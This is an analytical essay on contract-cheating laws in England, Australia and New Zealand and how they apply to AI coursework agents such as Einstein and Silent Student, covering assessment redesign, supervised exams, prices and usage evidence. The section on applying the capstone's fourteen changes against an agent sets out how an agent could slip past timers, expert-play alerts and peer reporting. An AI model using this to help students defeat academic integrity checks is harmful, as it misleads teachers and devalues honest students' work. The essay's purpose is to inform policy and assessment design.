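The essay mill provisions of England's Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 came into force in June 2022. They make it an offence to complete all or part of an assignment for a student, in the course of business, if the result couldn't reasonably be considered the student's own. This includes supplying material written for the assignment that the student could use in it. According to the government's explanatory notes on Part 4 of the Act, the offence covers freelancers as well as companies, but not tutoring or ordinary proofreading. Advertising such a service is a separate offence. The only penalty for either is a fine.

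Prosecutors don't have to show that the seller meant to help anyone cheat. A seller can escape conviction by proving that it didn't know, and couldn't with reasonable diligence have known, one of three facts: that the student might use the material in the assignment, that the student had to complete the assignment personally, or that the course didn't permit the help. A standard contract term denying any of these facts is not enough proof on its own.

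Unlike Australia, England left enforcement to the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, which have more pressing crimes to deal with. Even supporters didn't expect many cases. One argued in Times Higher Education's *Judge contract cheating law ‘on culture change, not prosecutions’* that the law's value lay in stopping advertisements and removing the excuse that essay mills were legal. Carrigan quotes a BBC report in which the Crown Prosecution Service and the Department for Education said they had no record of an offence reaching a first court hearing.

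The Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates UK advertising, has done more. In February 2023, for example, it challenged an advertisement by the essay mill BrilliantMinds that implied students could submit bought work as their own. Sellers in these cases usually agree to change the advertisement and pay no fine.

The ban doesn't seem to have deterred sellers. InterCardiff's *Essay mills preying on vulnerable students three years after ban* describes a student who received a barrage of messages from essay mills before she had even landed in the UK. This is an anecdote, and there could have been more messages without the ban. Traffic figures can't show whether the ban worked, because ChatGPT arrived five months after the offences took effect.

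*What can essay mills teach us about artificial intelligence*, published by BERA, argues that the ban failed because buying an essay is still legal and many of the biggest sellers are American. The second explanation is more convincing. Universities can already expel a student for buying an essay, and the threat of a harsh university penalty strongly affected demand in the British experiment, so it isn't clear what a criminal offence would add if nobody enforced it.

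American law hasn't stopped the trade either. Seventeen states have laws on contract cheating, and California has banned the sale of written work for academic credit since 1976. Forty years later, a seller in Los Angeles was still quoting prices for taking whole courses for students.

### A company that sells a coursework agent

The offences predate coursework agents, but much of their wording fits them. Silent Student, from the Wyoming startup Eldorado Ignition, is a useful test. According to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026), students log in to their school account through the app and select a course, and the software finds the assignments and enters the answers. On Canvas, it can write an essay, leaving the student only to approve it.

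In England, that looks like completing an assignment on a student's behalf in the course of business. The Act makes the seller responsible whatever the student does, although the company says that "the final responsibility lies with the students". The company also could not easily claim ignorance, because it recruits college students with videos of the software doing homework, and in November 2026 it reserved the right to suspend the accounts of professors and teaching assistants. The same evidence could help prove intent in New Zealand.

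Under the English law, the offence has to take place in England or Wales, so prosecutors would need to argue that a service run from Wyoming was provided there, and then get the company into court. Australia's law applies wherever the seller is, though collecting a penalty from a startup with no assets in the country would be hard. The regulator, TEQSA, could at least ask internet providers to block the website, which would make it harder for new customers to sign up.

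Australian law defines an academic cheating service as the provision or undertaking of "work" for students. In the Chegg judgment, the judge interpreted "work" as someone's intellectual labour rather than the product of that labour. A company selling an AI agent could now argue that it provides no "work" because no person laboured over the assignment.

That argument may well fail. The judge chose his reading because a narrower one would make the law much less useful, and he stressed that "undertaking" work refers to carrying out an action, which an agent does. He also said that Chegg would have lost under either reading. But the case involved human experts, and nobody asked him about software. Parliament could remove the doubt by amending the definition to include work done by a machine.

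### A general AI assistant

Gaumann and Veale argue that the laws in England and Australia could cover even ChatGPT, because neither requires the provider to intend cheating or know about it. England's law probably covers free versions too, since a company offering one is still acting in the course of business. New Zealand's law is much less likely to apply, because a company that serves hundreds of millions of people can say it didn't intend to give any particular student an advantage.

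Gaumann and Veale describe the English offence as one of strict liability, meaning that guilt doesn't depend on the seller's state of mind. But the defence of reasonable diligence makes it less strict. A chatbot company can plausibly say it had no way of knowing whether a request for an essay came from a student, or what the student's course allowed.

This defence is weaker for a company that sells an agent. To do a quiz on Canvas, the agent has to open the course site, where the assignment page or syllabus may explicitly forbid AI. A court might conclude that a company whose software reads the rule could, with reasonable diligence, have known about it. The company could reply that it doesn't monitor what its software reads for millions of users, and that doing so would invade their privacy.

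Advertising may be the easier offence to prove, because an advertisement shows what the product is for. Gaumann and Veale worry that if a general assistant counts as a cheating service, any advertisement for it would be illegal. The English Act seems narrower, because the advertiser must offer the cheating service or appear able to provide it. An advertisement about booking flights doesn't meet that test, but Perplexity's Facebook advertisement about multiple-choice homework comes much closer, if the company aimed it at students in England.

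Convicting a company of advertising would change little about what students can do, because the company could drop the advertisement and keep selling the same agent. Blocking the agent would cut off all its legitimate users, and governments would rather attract AI companies than prosecute them. Gaumann and Veale conclude that essay mill laws are a poor way to regulate general-purpose AI, although the laws as written may already apply to it.

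### A student who builds an agent

Mark Watkins, who directs an AI lab at the University of Mississippi, wrote in November 2026 that "anyone can now build a cheating tool using AI". When students build one for their own use, there is no seller to prosecute. The English Act also protects students who use a cheating service from charges of encouraging or assisting the offence.

England's offence doesn't apply to a student who gives the agent to classmates for free, because it only covers business activity. Australia's civil penalty has no such limit, so it could apply even though the law wasn't aimed at students. New Zealand's offence could apply if the student meant to give classmates an unfair advantage.

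| Who provides the agent | England | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company selling it for coursework | Covered, if the offence takes place in England or Wales | Probably covered, unless "work" excludes software | Covered, if intent can be proved |
| A company selling a general assistant | Arguable, depending on the defence of reasonable diligence | Arguable, with the same doubt about "work" | Unlikely |
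| A student, for their own use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A student, free to classmates | Not covered | Possibly a civil penalty | Possibly, if intent can be proved |

The entries for agents are readings of the law's wording, since no court in the three countries seems to have ruled on one.

### Pressure through other companies

Sellers also need advertising, payments and, increasingly, someone else's AI model, and the companies that supply these are easier to find than the sellers. QAA began pressing Facebook, YouTube and Google to drop essay mills in 2018, and in 2019 it persuaded PayPal to plan to remove them. When England's ban became law, the skills minister, Alex Burghart, asked internet platforms in writing to stop the advertising, according to Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022). In Australia, social media companies have removed posts and profiles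 at TEQSA's request, according to TEQSA's *Cheating websites blocked*.

Requests like these have had limited success. In autumn 2023, more than a year after the minister's letter, Gaumann and Veale searched the platforms' advertisement archives and found many ads for ordinary essay mills, as well as ads for new AI services. EssayAid, which claimed to be a British company, advertised on TikTok and promised an essay within 24 hours. Phrasly advertised on Google and offered a refund if a detector such as Turnitin flagged its text. None of the AI essay services they examined included the old disclaimer about reference use.

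Gaumann and Veale think that platforms could themselves be liable in England if they keep such advertisements up after being told about them. The Act makes this difficult because someone commits the advertising offence only by arranging an advertisement for a service that they themselves offer or appear able to provide, and a platform that carries another company's advertisement does neither. Prosecutors might be able to treat the platform as an accomplice, but for the most part, pressure to remove the advertisements depends on the platform's goodwill.

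They suggest that universities jointly pay people to search for sellers and report them to platforms, payment firms and AI companies. Reporting them to AI companies may be the most useful, since many of these sites are wrappers, which pass the student's request to another company's model. The AI company could close the seller's account without anyone going to court or knowing who the seller is. A seller could respond by running a freely downloadable model on rented computers, but that would take more effort.

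This would also work against specialised coursework agents, at least the small ones. A trademark complaint ended the Einstein agent in 2026, so a product that depends on one company can be easy to stop. It wouldn't work against a general assistant. PayPal wouldn't agree to stop taking payments for ChatGPT, and the AI company would have to cut off its own service. Gaumann and Veale see a similar conflict of interest in leaving platforms to interpret these laws, because some platforms sell AI services that a broad reading would make illegal.

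In Times Higher Education's *Call to force AI firms to help universities catch essay cheats* (2024), Veale also suggests that universities send their exam questions securely to the large AI companies during assessment periods. The companies would answer students as usual, but keep the results in a bank that plagiarism software could search. He and Gaumann would give companies that cooperate in this way a legal safe harbour, exempting them from prosecution as essay mills.

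This has the advantage of targeting companies that are big enough to find and don't want to look like criminals. It would help most with essays, where a match between the student's text and a stored answer would be strong evidence. It would help little with quizzes, where every correct answer is the same, and not at all with a model running on the student's own laptop. The companies would also have to store more of what their users write, including users who were only revising.

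### Rules for the student

These laws are often hard to enforce against the sellers that are easiest to condemn. Other sellers are easy to take action against, but their products have many lawful uses. University rules avoid both problems because they apply to the student, whichever tool the student used.

The Korea Daily reports that in May 2026, Queen's University in Canada announced it would treat delegating an assignment entirely to AI as ghostwriting, even in courses that allow AI. Unlike the laws in England, Australia and New Zealand, this rule covers agents that students build themselves.

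The word "entirely" is the weak point, because a student who rewrites the introduction, or claims to have suggested the topic, can say they delegated only part of the work. Australia's definition avoids this by covering work that forms "a substantial part" of a task. A university could borrow that wording, but would then have to explain how much of an essay AI may write in a course that permits AI use.

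Universities also have to show that the delegation happened. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on students' declarations, vivas (oral examinations) and admissions. Enforcing rules this way penalises students who tell the truth the most. In August 2026, Korea University advised professors to consider the drafting process and whether students can explain the work in their own words, which is a more promising approach to cases of full delegation.

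A government can also put pressure on universities. In Australia, TEQSA enforces standards for all higher education providers, including standards on academic integrity. A bill introduced in November 2026 would make compliance a condition of registration and let TEQSA order a provider to fix a breach by a deadline, according to *TEQSA reform legislation* (Norton, 2026). At present, TEQSA's main sanctions are to shorten a university's registration, which doesn't directly fix anything, or to cancel it, which would be disproportionate in most cases. If the bill passes, TEQSA could in principle require a university to change how it assesses a course that an agent can complete, without identifying the agent or its seller.

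## A business course redesigned to stop outsourcing

A university can also make outsourcing harder by changing the work it sets, without catching students or sellers. Few studies have measured whether this works. In *Removing the opportunity for contract cheating in business capstones*, Baird and Clare (2017) describe a course in Western Australia where suspected misconduct cases fell from 183 to 27 in the year after a redesign.

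The course was a capstone, a final course that draws a degree together, and every commerce student at the university had to pass it to graduate. About 2,500 students took it each year, in Australia and abroad. In teams of five, they ran a simulated company for eight rounds, each representing a year, against four other student teams and a computer competitor. The simulation was worth 40% of the mark, including 25% for the company's results. A case study was worth 20%, a presentation 20%, and ten weekly online tests 20% in total.

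### How the cheating came to light

A new coordinator took over at the end of 2014 with no reason to suspect a problem. During 2015, a student in Sydney wrote in anonymous course feedback that three of the five teams in the class had paid the same person to play for them. Students in Malaysia complained that more senior students were helping teams get full marks, but didn't mention payment. Students in Singapore and Perth made similar comments.

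The simulation's records supported the complaints. Suspected teams often had unusually few logins and saves, and many teams in different classes had almost identical data, although they faced different rivals. Some students spent three to five minutes on a preparation task that should have taken one to three hours. When staff interviewed accused students, many from teams with full marks did not understand the simulation.

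The university annulled 51 grades, which kept students from graduating, and revoked some degrees. If each of the 183 cases involved a different student, those students made up about 7% of the year's intake. That is near the top of the estimated 2% to 8% of Australian students who have ever paid for an assignment, though some of the help in these cases seems to have been free.

### Fourteen changes

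Baird and Clare explain the redesign through situational crime prevention, which tries to make an offence less attractive at the moment someone considers it. The theory assumes that people respond more to immediate effort, risk and reward than to later punishment. Its 25 techniques fall into five groups. Steering locks raise the effort of stealing a car, security cameras raise the risk of robbing a shop, and ink tags that ruin stolen clothes cut the reward. The other two groups reduce provocations, such as stress and peer pressure, and remove excuses, for example by posting the rules.

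The paper's abstract calls the redesign theory-based, but the coordinator didn't know the theory at the time. He worked out the changes over a summer with the simulation's American supplier and colleagues in the faculty. Baird and Clare met at a forum in late 2016 and then matched each change to the techniques:

| Change | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|
| Anonymous report form inside the simulation | Raise risk, counter peer pressure |
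| One random member of each team switches company halfway through | Raise effort and risk, counter peer pressure |
| Automatic alert when a team plays like an expert | Raise effort and risk, reduce temptation |
| Different market conditions for every class | Cut reward, reduce temptation |
| Stronger computer competitor, so that an easy win looks suspicious | Raise risk |
| Free optional practice | Reduce stress, remove excuses |
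| Timer on the preparation task | Raise risk |
| Two-page handout on misconduct and penalties | Reduce temptation, remove excuses |
| Posters on misconduct procedures, and tutors describing past cases | Cut reward, discourage imitation |
| Teams present an analysis of another team's company | Raise effort, cut reward, reduce temptation |
| Weekly tests moved into class under supervision | Raise effort and risk |
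| Requests to file-sharing sites to remove course material | Raise effort, cut reward |
| Tutors briefed on past cases and told to report anything odd | Raise effort and risk |
| New case-study videos, each used once | Raise effort, cut reward |

Several of these changes also helped students learn. Switching students between companies mirrored working life, and analysing eight years of a rival's decisions within a week resembled consultancy work. Baird and Clare say the redesign did not stop honest students from getting high grades, but they publish no marks to support this.

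### From 183 cases to 27

Cases fell by 85%, to 27. TEQSA thanks Baird and Clare in its *Good practice note addressing contract cheating* for a case study of a successful innovation. But the course had no control group, such as a campus that kept the old assessments for another year, so the redesign may not account for the whole drop.

The penalties alone could have deterred the next year's students from outsourcing. They were harsh by Australian standards, since Study International reports that most outsourced assignments led to a warning or counselling, and only 3% of cases ended in suspension. In the British essay experiment, a severe penalty cut demand sharply even when the risk of being caught was small. The fourteen changes also took effect together, so nobody can tell which mattered.

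Some students may have switched to another way of cheating. In early 2016, two members of a five-person team in Perth reported that a team-mate's friend in Singapore, who claimed to be a world expert at the simulation, was telling the team what to do. When students enter someone else's decisions themselves, the login records can look normal. Staff learned of this case only because the two came forward with screenshots. The university didn't investigate the two students.

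Still, some of the fall is probably real. Missed cases could explain all of it only if staff had become almost seven times worse at noticing cheating just after gaining a timer, an alert system and a report form. Baird appears to have been the coordinator, since his slides mention an email from "my instructor in Sydney", so he would have been judging his own work.

### Which tasks students outsource

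The 2016 Australian survey asked about types of assessment as well as cheating. *Contract cheating and assessment design* (Bretag, Harper and colleagues, 2019) analysed the same students' views and those of 1,147 teaching staff. Students thought the four kinds of task least likely to be outsourced were work done in class, personalised tasks, vivas and reflections on practical placements (The Conversation, *Doing away with essays won't necessarily stop students cheating*).

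These were also the tasks that teachers set least often, presumably because they take more time. Bretag and colleagues found that teachers who felt that their university supported teaching were more likely to set them. Both students and staff thought outsourcing was most likely when a task had a short deadline or counted for a lot of the mark. They apparently thought short deadlines drove students to look for a ghostwriter, even though a ghostwriter may need several days to do the work.

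These answers are opinions about what students might do, and records of what students have outsourced are less reassuring. Studiosity's *Contract cheating in Australian higher education* reports that the same project examined 200 requests to essay-writing services and more than 500 proven cases from two universities. It found no link between outsourcing and how "authentic" a task was, meaning how closely it resembled professional work. In education, every request was for a highly authentic task, though this may partly be because education courses set mostly authentic tasks. The requests still show that authentic tasks can be outsourced, and students ordered reflections as well.

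Students can outsource any unsupervised task by passing the instructions on to a writer. If the task calls for personal details, they can send those too.

### The same changes against an agent

Three of the fourteen changes worked by making old answers useless, and they would do little against an agent. Giving classes different market conditions stops a winning set of figures from working in another class, but an agent can read its own class's figures and work out new decisions from them. New videos and takedown requests keep students from finding last year's case study, which an agent doesn't need. Nobody seems to have published a test of an agent on this simulation, so how well one would play is unknown.

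The timer would catch only careless users, because a student can tell the agent to wait an hour before submitting. The stronger computer competitor and the expert alert are triggered only when a cheating team plays too well. A student who only wants to pass could have the agent play like an average team, which would trigger neither.

If students used agents instead of hired experts, the report form would probably lose most of its informants. When a team hires an expert, up to five people know, and in Perth two of them talked. One student can use an agent for the case study or the preparation task without telling anybody. Briefed tutors would have fewer oddities to report and fewer proven cases to describe to the next class. The handout would still help if it named agents, because students could no longer say they hadn't known the rule. Practice would help struggling students as much as before,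 though using an agent is now easier than practising.

Moving a student to another company halfway through should still work fairly well. The student has to explain the old team's strategy to new team-mates, or at least join their discussions, and will have little to say if an agent made every decision. Presenting on a rival's company is a weaker check than it looks, because an agent could analyse eight rounds of results and write a script for the student to read aloud, much as Joey Sanchez's company did. The tutor would still have to ask unscripted questions.

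The supervised tests are the strongest of the fourteen, because an agent can't take a student's place in the classroom. They also needed little extra staffing here, because the course already met in classes of about 25 with a tutor present.

Universities often suggest other remedies that the capstone didn't rely on:

- **Personalised tasks** cost a ghostwriter extra time, but an agent can tailor an essay to a student's home town as easily as write a general one. They help when the agent can't get the information, such as what happened on a placement, and somebody checks the answer.
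- **Short deadlines** are worse than useless. They rule out many human writers but not software, and they add the pressure that makes students want help.
- **Staged drafts** make an agent do a few more steps. It can write an outline in week three and a rough version in week six, and revise both in response to comments. Drafts become useful when a teacher discusses them with the student.
- **Vivas** hinder full delegation most, as long as they take place in person.

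### Supervised assessment comes back

The University of Sydney's two-lane model classifies every assessment as secure or open. Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and the teacher decides whether students may use AI. Open assessments are unsupervised, and students may use any AI without teachers being able to ban it. Staff sorted courses into these categories for the second half of 2025 and then for 2026, according to the university's assessment pages.

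The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* classifies online quizzes, take-home assignments and orals by video call as open. Including video calls was reasonable, because staff at an April 2025 meeting saw examples of AI helping students in online oral exams (University of Sydney, 2025). The model also changes what counts as contract cheating, since a student who hands an open task to an agent may break no rule if the task allows any AI.

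The deterrent is that students who skip the learning will fail the secure assessments, but whether they then fail the course depends on how the marks are weighted. Suppose that open work counts for 60% of a course and a supervised exam for 40%, the pass mark is 50%, and an agent averages 85% on the open work. The student earns 51% of the total from the open work alone and passes even with a blank exam paper. The student fails only if the course also requires a pass in the exam, which the university calls a hurdle. The university says that some disciplines are considering hurdles, but it also suggests that open tasks should probably carry more weight because students put more effort into them. Without a hurdle, giving open tasks more weight would make an agent more useful to students.

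Sydney checks learning across a whole degree, so some courses may have only open assessments, with the supervised test in a later course or at the end of the year. If people respond mostly to immediate risks, as crime prevention theory assumes, an exam next week will deter cheating more than one next year.

Two cases from the United States suggest that supervision makes a large difference. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports a study of 3.2 million maths problems on the learning platform ALEKS. After ChatGPT's release, college students spent 27% less time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, relative to graph problems, which they had to work on within the platform. The difference disappeared in supervised tests.

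*Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026) describes the other case, an economics course at Brown University. The professor, Roberto Serrano, announced take-home exams for spring 2026, and 86 students enrolled in a course that usually drew 30 at most. They averaged 96% on the midterm, compared with 65% to 80% in earlier classes. He then moved the final into a classroom. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more missed the final, and 22 of those 27 had scored 100% on the midterm. The students who took the final averaged 48%.

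The final may have been harder, and students who expected to take it at home may have prepared less. The jump in enrolment is a separate and perhaps more important finding. Some students may choose a course because its assessment is unsupervised, so a department that secures its courses could push those students towards departments that haven't.

England's regulator, the Office for Students, moved in the same direction in November 2026, when it urged universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Its research with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, drew on more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions. One of its conclusions, according to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026), is that relying on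 AI detectors is a dead end. The research gathered the views of staff and students through discussions and interviews, so it can't establish how well exams deter outsourcing.

English universities would have to change a lot. In 2024, 78% of UK universities asked by the think tank Policy Exchange relied on remote online exams for marks that counted, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*. UCL's law school has already increased its use of in-person assessment.

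### What supervision costs

Vivas take a lot of staff time. Giving each of the capstone's 2,500 students a 20-minute viva with one examiner would take 833 hours for the examining alone, or about 22 weeks of full-time work. In *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by QAA, staff described this problem with both process portfolios and oral exams, and said that universities struggled to find rooms large enough for in-person exams. Students said that assessing their working process could feel like a check on whether they had cheated. McVitty notes that most universities are attempting these changes without much money. Some are going ahead anyway, including the business schools in Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026).

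In-person assessments also need effective supervision. *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It* (Kumar, 2026) describes a student's account of an in-class assessment in a large lecture hall where many students took out their phones and consulted ChatGPT. Smart glasses are harder to spot than phones. *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that, after a case in New Zealand, an expert warned that banning the glasses would not solve the problem. Using them is far from full delegation, because the student still has to attend and write the answers, but it weakens the exam as a hurdle.

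Exams also leave out some of what degrees are supposed to teach. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do, partly because it tests students' skills poorly. Rust (2026) argues in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities can protect assessment without scrapping coursework. The capstone offers some support for this, because it kept its simulation and case study and supervised only the weekly tests.

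Disabled students may lose more than others. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), in *Making AI work for students*, found that AI tools removed barriers for some disabled students and some whose first language isn't English. A closed-book exam takes those tools away. Staff told QAA that spoken assessments may also be less accessible. *The off-ramp*, a critique of Sydney's model, argues that relying on secure assessment will roll back inclusive education. Sydney responds by offering adjustments, practice and several attempts, which would add to the cost.

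By Sydney's definition, a fully online course has no secure assessment unless its students travel to one, which many can't easily do because of jobs or families. Some students in Fleming and Harrison-Graves's study felt pressure to use AI to save time when they were busy, so the students least able to attend an exam may also be among those most tempted to use an agent.

One or two supervised exams a year at a centre near home would be easier to manage than weekly attendance, but somebody would have to pay for the centres. Students would also have to pass each exam to pass the course, or they could still pass on marks from coursework an agent did.

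## Two coursework agents sold to students in 2026

In February 2026 a 22-year-old programmer, Advait Paliwal, began selling Einstein, an agent that would do a student's courses on Canvas. His company, Companion, withdrew it within days. Around September a Wyoming startup, Eldorado Ignition, launched a similar product called Silent Student, which was still on sale in mid-November. Neither company seems to have published how many students signed up, so we can learn more from these cases about price than about uptake.

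### Einstein's few days on sale

Paliwal dropped out of a master's programme in computer science at Brown University in 2024, according to an Inside Higher Ed report reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Landymore's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* reports that Paliwal described Einstein as "OpenClaw as a student". OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers for jobs such as answering email. Companion promised that students could "set him up and forget about it", and that Einstein would log in to Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework before the deadline.

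Companion offered to track the course as well as do the work, so a customer might never learn that an assignment existed. Its website had an entry for students who wanted to do an assignment themselves, and Landymore thought parts of the site could pass for parody.

Durham University's *Agentic browsers and Companions* listed Companion's plans at $40, $100 and $200 a month on 24 February. Durham warned that customers would probably have to buy extra AI credits. A three-year degree on the most expensive plan would have cost $7,200 before credits. Durham also noted that Companion's list of common questions included whether a professor would know, but that the company didn't answer it.

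Landymore doubted that the product worked as described and suspected that people might secretly be doing some of the work. Lila Shroff of The Atlantic tried it on a free online statistics course. According to Jacobs's summary of the test in *Hooked on AI*, Einstein finished eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour with a perfect score, but it took one of the quizzes 15 times. Few graded courses allow that many attempts, so the perfect score is weak evidence of the mark a paying customer would have got.

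Teachers objected, and Paliwal told Landymore that some had sent threats. Companion then rewrote its website, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026). It replaced the offer to "knock out assignments" while students slept with one to prepare flashcards and study plans overnight, and removed references to writing students' essays.

On 26 February Companion took the product down. Paliwal said the reason was a letter from CMG Worldwide, which licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. CMG objected partly to the cheating, calling the link between Einstein and such a tool "deeply objectionable", but its legal power came from the name. Teachers' complaints had only changed the advertising, so a seller using a different name could have kept the product available.

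### Silent Student

Eldorado Ignition recruited college students with the slogan "Your nights, back", according to The Korea Daily. Its agent works with Google Classroom as well as Canvas. The cheapest plan costs $11.99 a month and covers one or two subjects. An unlimited personal plan costs $49.99.

The company's main evidence that the agent works is a video of it doing a mock assignment. The agent reads a graph in a chemistry problem, calculates the current through a resistor in a circuit and submits its answers in 3 minutes and 33 seconds, scoring 8 out of 8. The company chose the assignment and could have filmed many attempts, so the video can't show how the agent would do across a term.

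The launch immediately set off a backlash among American educators that was still going two months later, The Korea Daily reports. Watkins criticised the product in his newsletter on 13 November 2026. The next day Lia Berman Williams, a mathematics professor at the University of Alaska, posted a link to the website and wrote that she was "appalled as a professor". On 17 November the company changed its policy so that it could suspend or close the accounts of professors and teaching assistants without notice.

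That rule makes some commercial sense, because a teacher with an account could run their own assignments through the agent and learn what its answers look like. But a teacher can do much the same with a general-purpose agent, or sign up without saying they teach, so the rule probably does little to keep those answers from teachers.

### What a course costs now

The human prices in this table are from the mock course of 2014 and the Craigslist sellers of 2016.

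| Who does the work | Price | Cost for three months | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hired for the mock course | $917 a course | $917 | One course |
| Cheapest human stand-ins | $600 a course | $600 | One course |
| Einstein | $40 to $200 a month, plus any extra credits | $120 to $600 | Work on Canvas |
| Silent Student, cheapest plan | $11.99 a month | $36 | One or two subjects |
| Silent Student, unlimited plan | $49.99 a month | $150 | All subjects |
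| ChatGPT's agent, autumn 2025 | $20 a month | $60 | Any task |
| Comet, autumn 2025 | Free to students | $0 | Any task |

Three months of Silent Student's cheapest plan cost about a twenty-fifth of the $917 Baley paid, or about $18 per subject for a student who used it for two. The gap is wider after adjusting for inflation since 2014. But Baley's $917 also paid for a presentation script and a promise of an A, which the company kept. Nobody has published a test of what grade Silent Student would earn in a course with a real instructor.

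The price gap is widest for a whole degree. An American bachelor's degree usually takes about 40 courses, so even the cheapest human stand-ins would have charged around $24,000. Silent Student's unlimited plan would cost about $1,800 for nine months a year over four years. Simonds and Gallagher gave cost as one reason students rarely outsource an entire degree, but that reason now mostly no longer applies to the coursework.

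Silent Student's prices also depend on how much of a student's work it does. A student with two subjects on the cheapest plan pays $6 a month per subject, while a student with five on the unlimited plan pays $10 per subject, even though buying in bulk normally lowers the price of each item. Perhaps the company expects students who hand over a full course load to be more desperate and charges them more, much as the Craigslist sellers charged more for a better grade. Or a few very heavy users may make the unlimited plan expensive to run.

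### Why prices will probably keep falling

The lowest price for a specialised coursework agent fell from $40 a month in February to about $12 in the autumn. There are good reasons to expect further falls, though two sellers are too few to establish a trend.

Sellers of these products are easy to embarrass, but they are also easy to replace because the products are easy to copy. In *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, Watkins thought Paliwal had probably built Einstein quickly by having AI write a wrapper around OpenClaw. Wrappers for students predate ChatGPT. In October 2022 Watkins came across Moonbeam, a writing app built on GPT-3 whose developer had begun advertising it to students as a way to cheat. He complained to OpenAI and criticised the developer on Twitter, and by November the advertising to students had stopped.

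General-purpose agents are the larger threat to their prices. Fortune (2025) describes a wave of free offers to students from Perplexity, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. When a video showed Perplexity's Comet completing an online Coursera course, the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied "Absolutely don't do this", but the free product could still do it. A student who already has such an agent pays nothing extra to use it on a quiz, so a specialised seller has to offer something worth $12 more.

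A seller also has to pay for the computing each task uses. Suppose a student on the $49.99 plan takes five courses, each with four small tasks a week. That is 80 tasks in four weeks, so the company loses money if the average task costs it more than about 62 cents. I don't know what a task costs. But prices can't stay far above that cost for long when a rival can build the same product in a few days, and the big AI companies can afford to charge students less than cost to win them as customers.

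The feature most worth paying extra for is probably that the service starts the work without being reminded. The company that took Joey's course never needed prompting, and both Einstein and Silent Student find the assignments themselves. Students who miss deadlines are also bad at remembering to start an agent. Watkins doubted that many students would set up their own agents, because they are drawn to AI by how little effort it takes. He expected them to use the agents built into AI browsers. If those browsers begin checking for new coursework on a schedule, the specialised seller loses this advantage too.

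Sellers could also charge for a guarantee. Some human stand-ins promised at least a B, and a software company could refund the subscription if a student got less. A $36 refund is cheap, and students who can't judge an essay might value the promise. An honest seller could afford the guarantee more easily than a bad one, which makes it a useful sign of quality in a market for lemons. But it works only if students believe the seller will pay, and the essay mills offered guarantees freely.

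ChatGPT's effect on the essay trade suggests the other possibility, which is charging students to disguise the agent's work. Neither product seems to have sold this separately.

I doubt that the fall from $12 to nothing matters much to students who were already willing to buy. In the calculation from the British essay experiment, cutting the price of an essay from £5 to zero raised the share of buyers by only two percentage points. A free agent does change which agent these students use, and whether students who would never have entered a card number try one.

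### How many students use agents

The most prominent account of students using agents is Dana Goldstein and Alan Blinder's New York Times report of 10 August 2026. According to rawveg's *Six Words and a Login*, an AI-assisted blog post about the report, a six-word instruction was enough to get a quiz done. The reporters also tested the three tools that students use most, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly, and none refused to write a student's paper. According to Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器”* (2026), a Chinese summary, some American students hand over entire online courses to agents and spend the time on their phones or playing games. The hosts of the podcast This Week in Startups noted that this happens mainly in asynchronous courses, where students watch recorded lectures and never meet the teacher or each other live.

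None of these three accounts says how many students have used an agent to do their coursework. The closest figures in rawveg's post come from the education analyst Phil Hill, who found that 26.5% of American students in autumn 2024 took all their courses at a distance and about 54.8% took at least one online. These figures cap the number of students who could hand an online course to an agent, and the number who do may be a small fraction of that. Interviews with students who did it show that it happens, but not how common it is, because reporters look for such students.

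Company logs avoid the problem of students lying. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Harvard and Perplexity, analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet and its agent. According to TechDefused, 43% of students' agent queries were for learning and research.

The 43% is a share of queries from people who had already chosen one company's agent, not a share of students who cheat. "Learning and research" covers finding a journal article as well as submitting a quiz. Suppose 50 students out of 1,000 use Comet's agent and make 500 queries between them, 215 of which (43%) are for learning. The percentage would be the same whether five students made all 215 by having the agent do their courses or all 50 made about four each to look up readings. The figure also excludes students who used a different agent.

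*Patterns from My Classes* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It compares one instructor's quiz logs from September and November 2025, looking for students who answered with unnatural speed and accuracy. The instructor found nothing suspicious in the September logs, but by November several accounts in each class looked suspicious, and the instructor could reproduce some of the patterns with Comet. Nearly all the suspected students admitted using AI when the instructor emailed them.

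The timing fits the use of Comet, which Perplexity made free to students that autumn. But the students admitted using AI, and some may have copied questions into a chatbot by hand. The instructor was not sure what the logs showed and chose not to accuse anyone based on them. Students might also have become faster and more alike without help after a few quizzes. Even if every suspicion was right, the evidence comes from the classes of one instructor who was alarmed enough to look, so it may not be typical.

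The large surveys are too old to measure how many students use agents to do their coursework. The 9% figure comes from the biggest study of AI cheating, published in Science in 2026, but Kumar points out that its data come from spring 2024. Students couldn't easily get an agent to do a course then, so the study can't have counted any who did.

Kerra, a milder tool that read students' Canvas data, drew sign-ups at the University of Notre Dame. Sign-ups at a single university are more useful in one way, because the number of students there is known. But signing up takes a minute, and some people never come back. More importantly, Kerra read students' deadlines and course material but didn't submit their work. The sign-ups are therefore evidence that students will connect an outside program to their course account, which is a step towards using a coursework agent, but they don't show how many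 would go on to use one.

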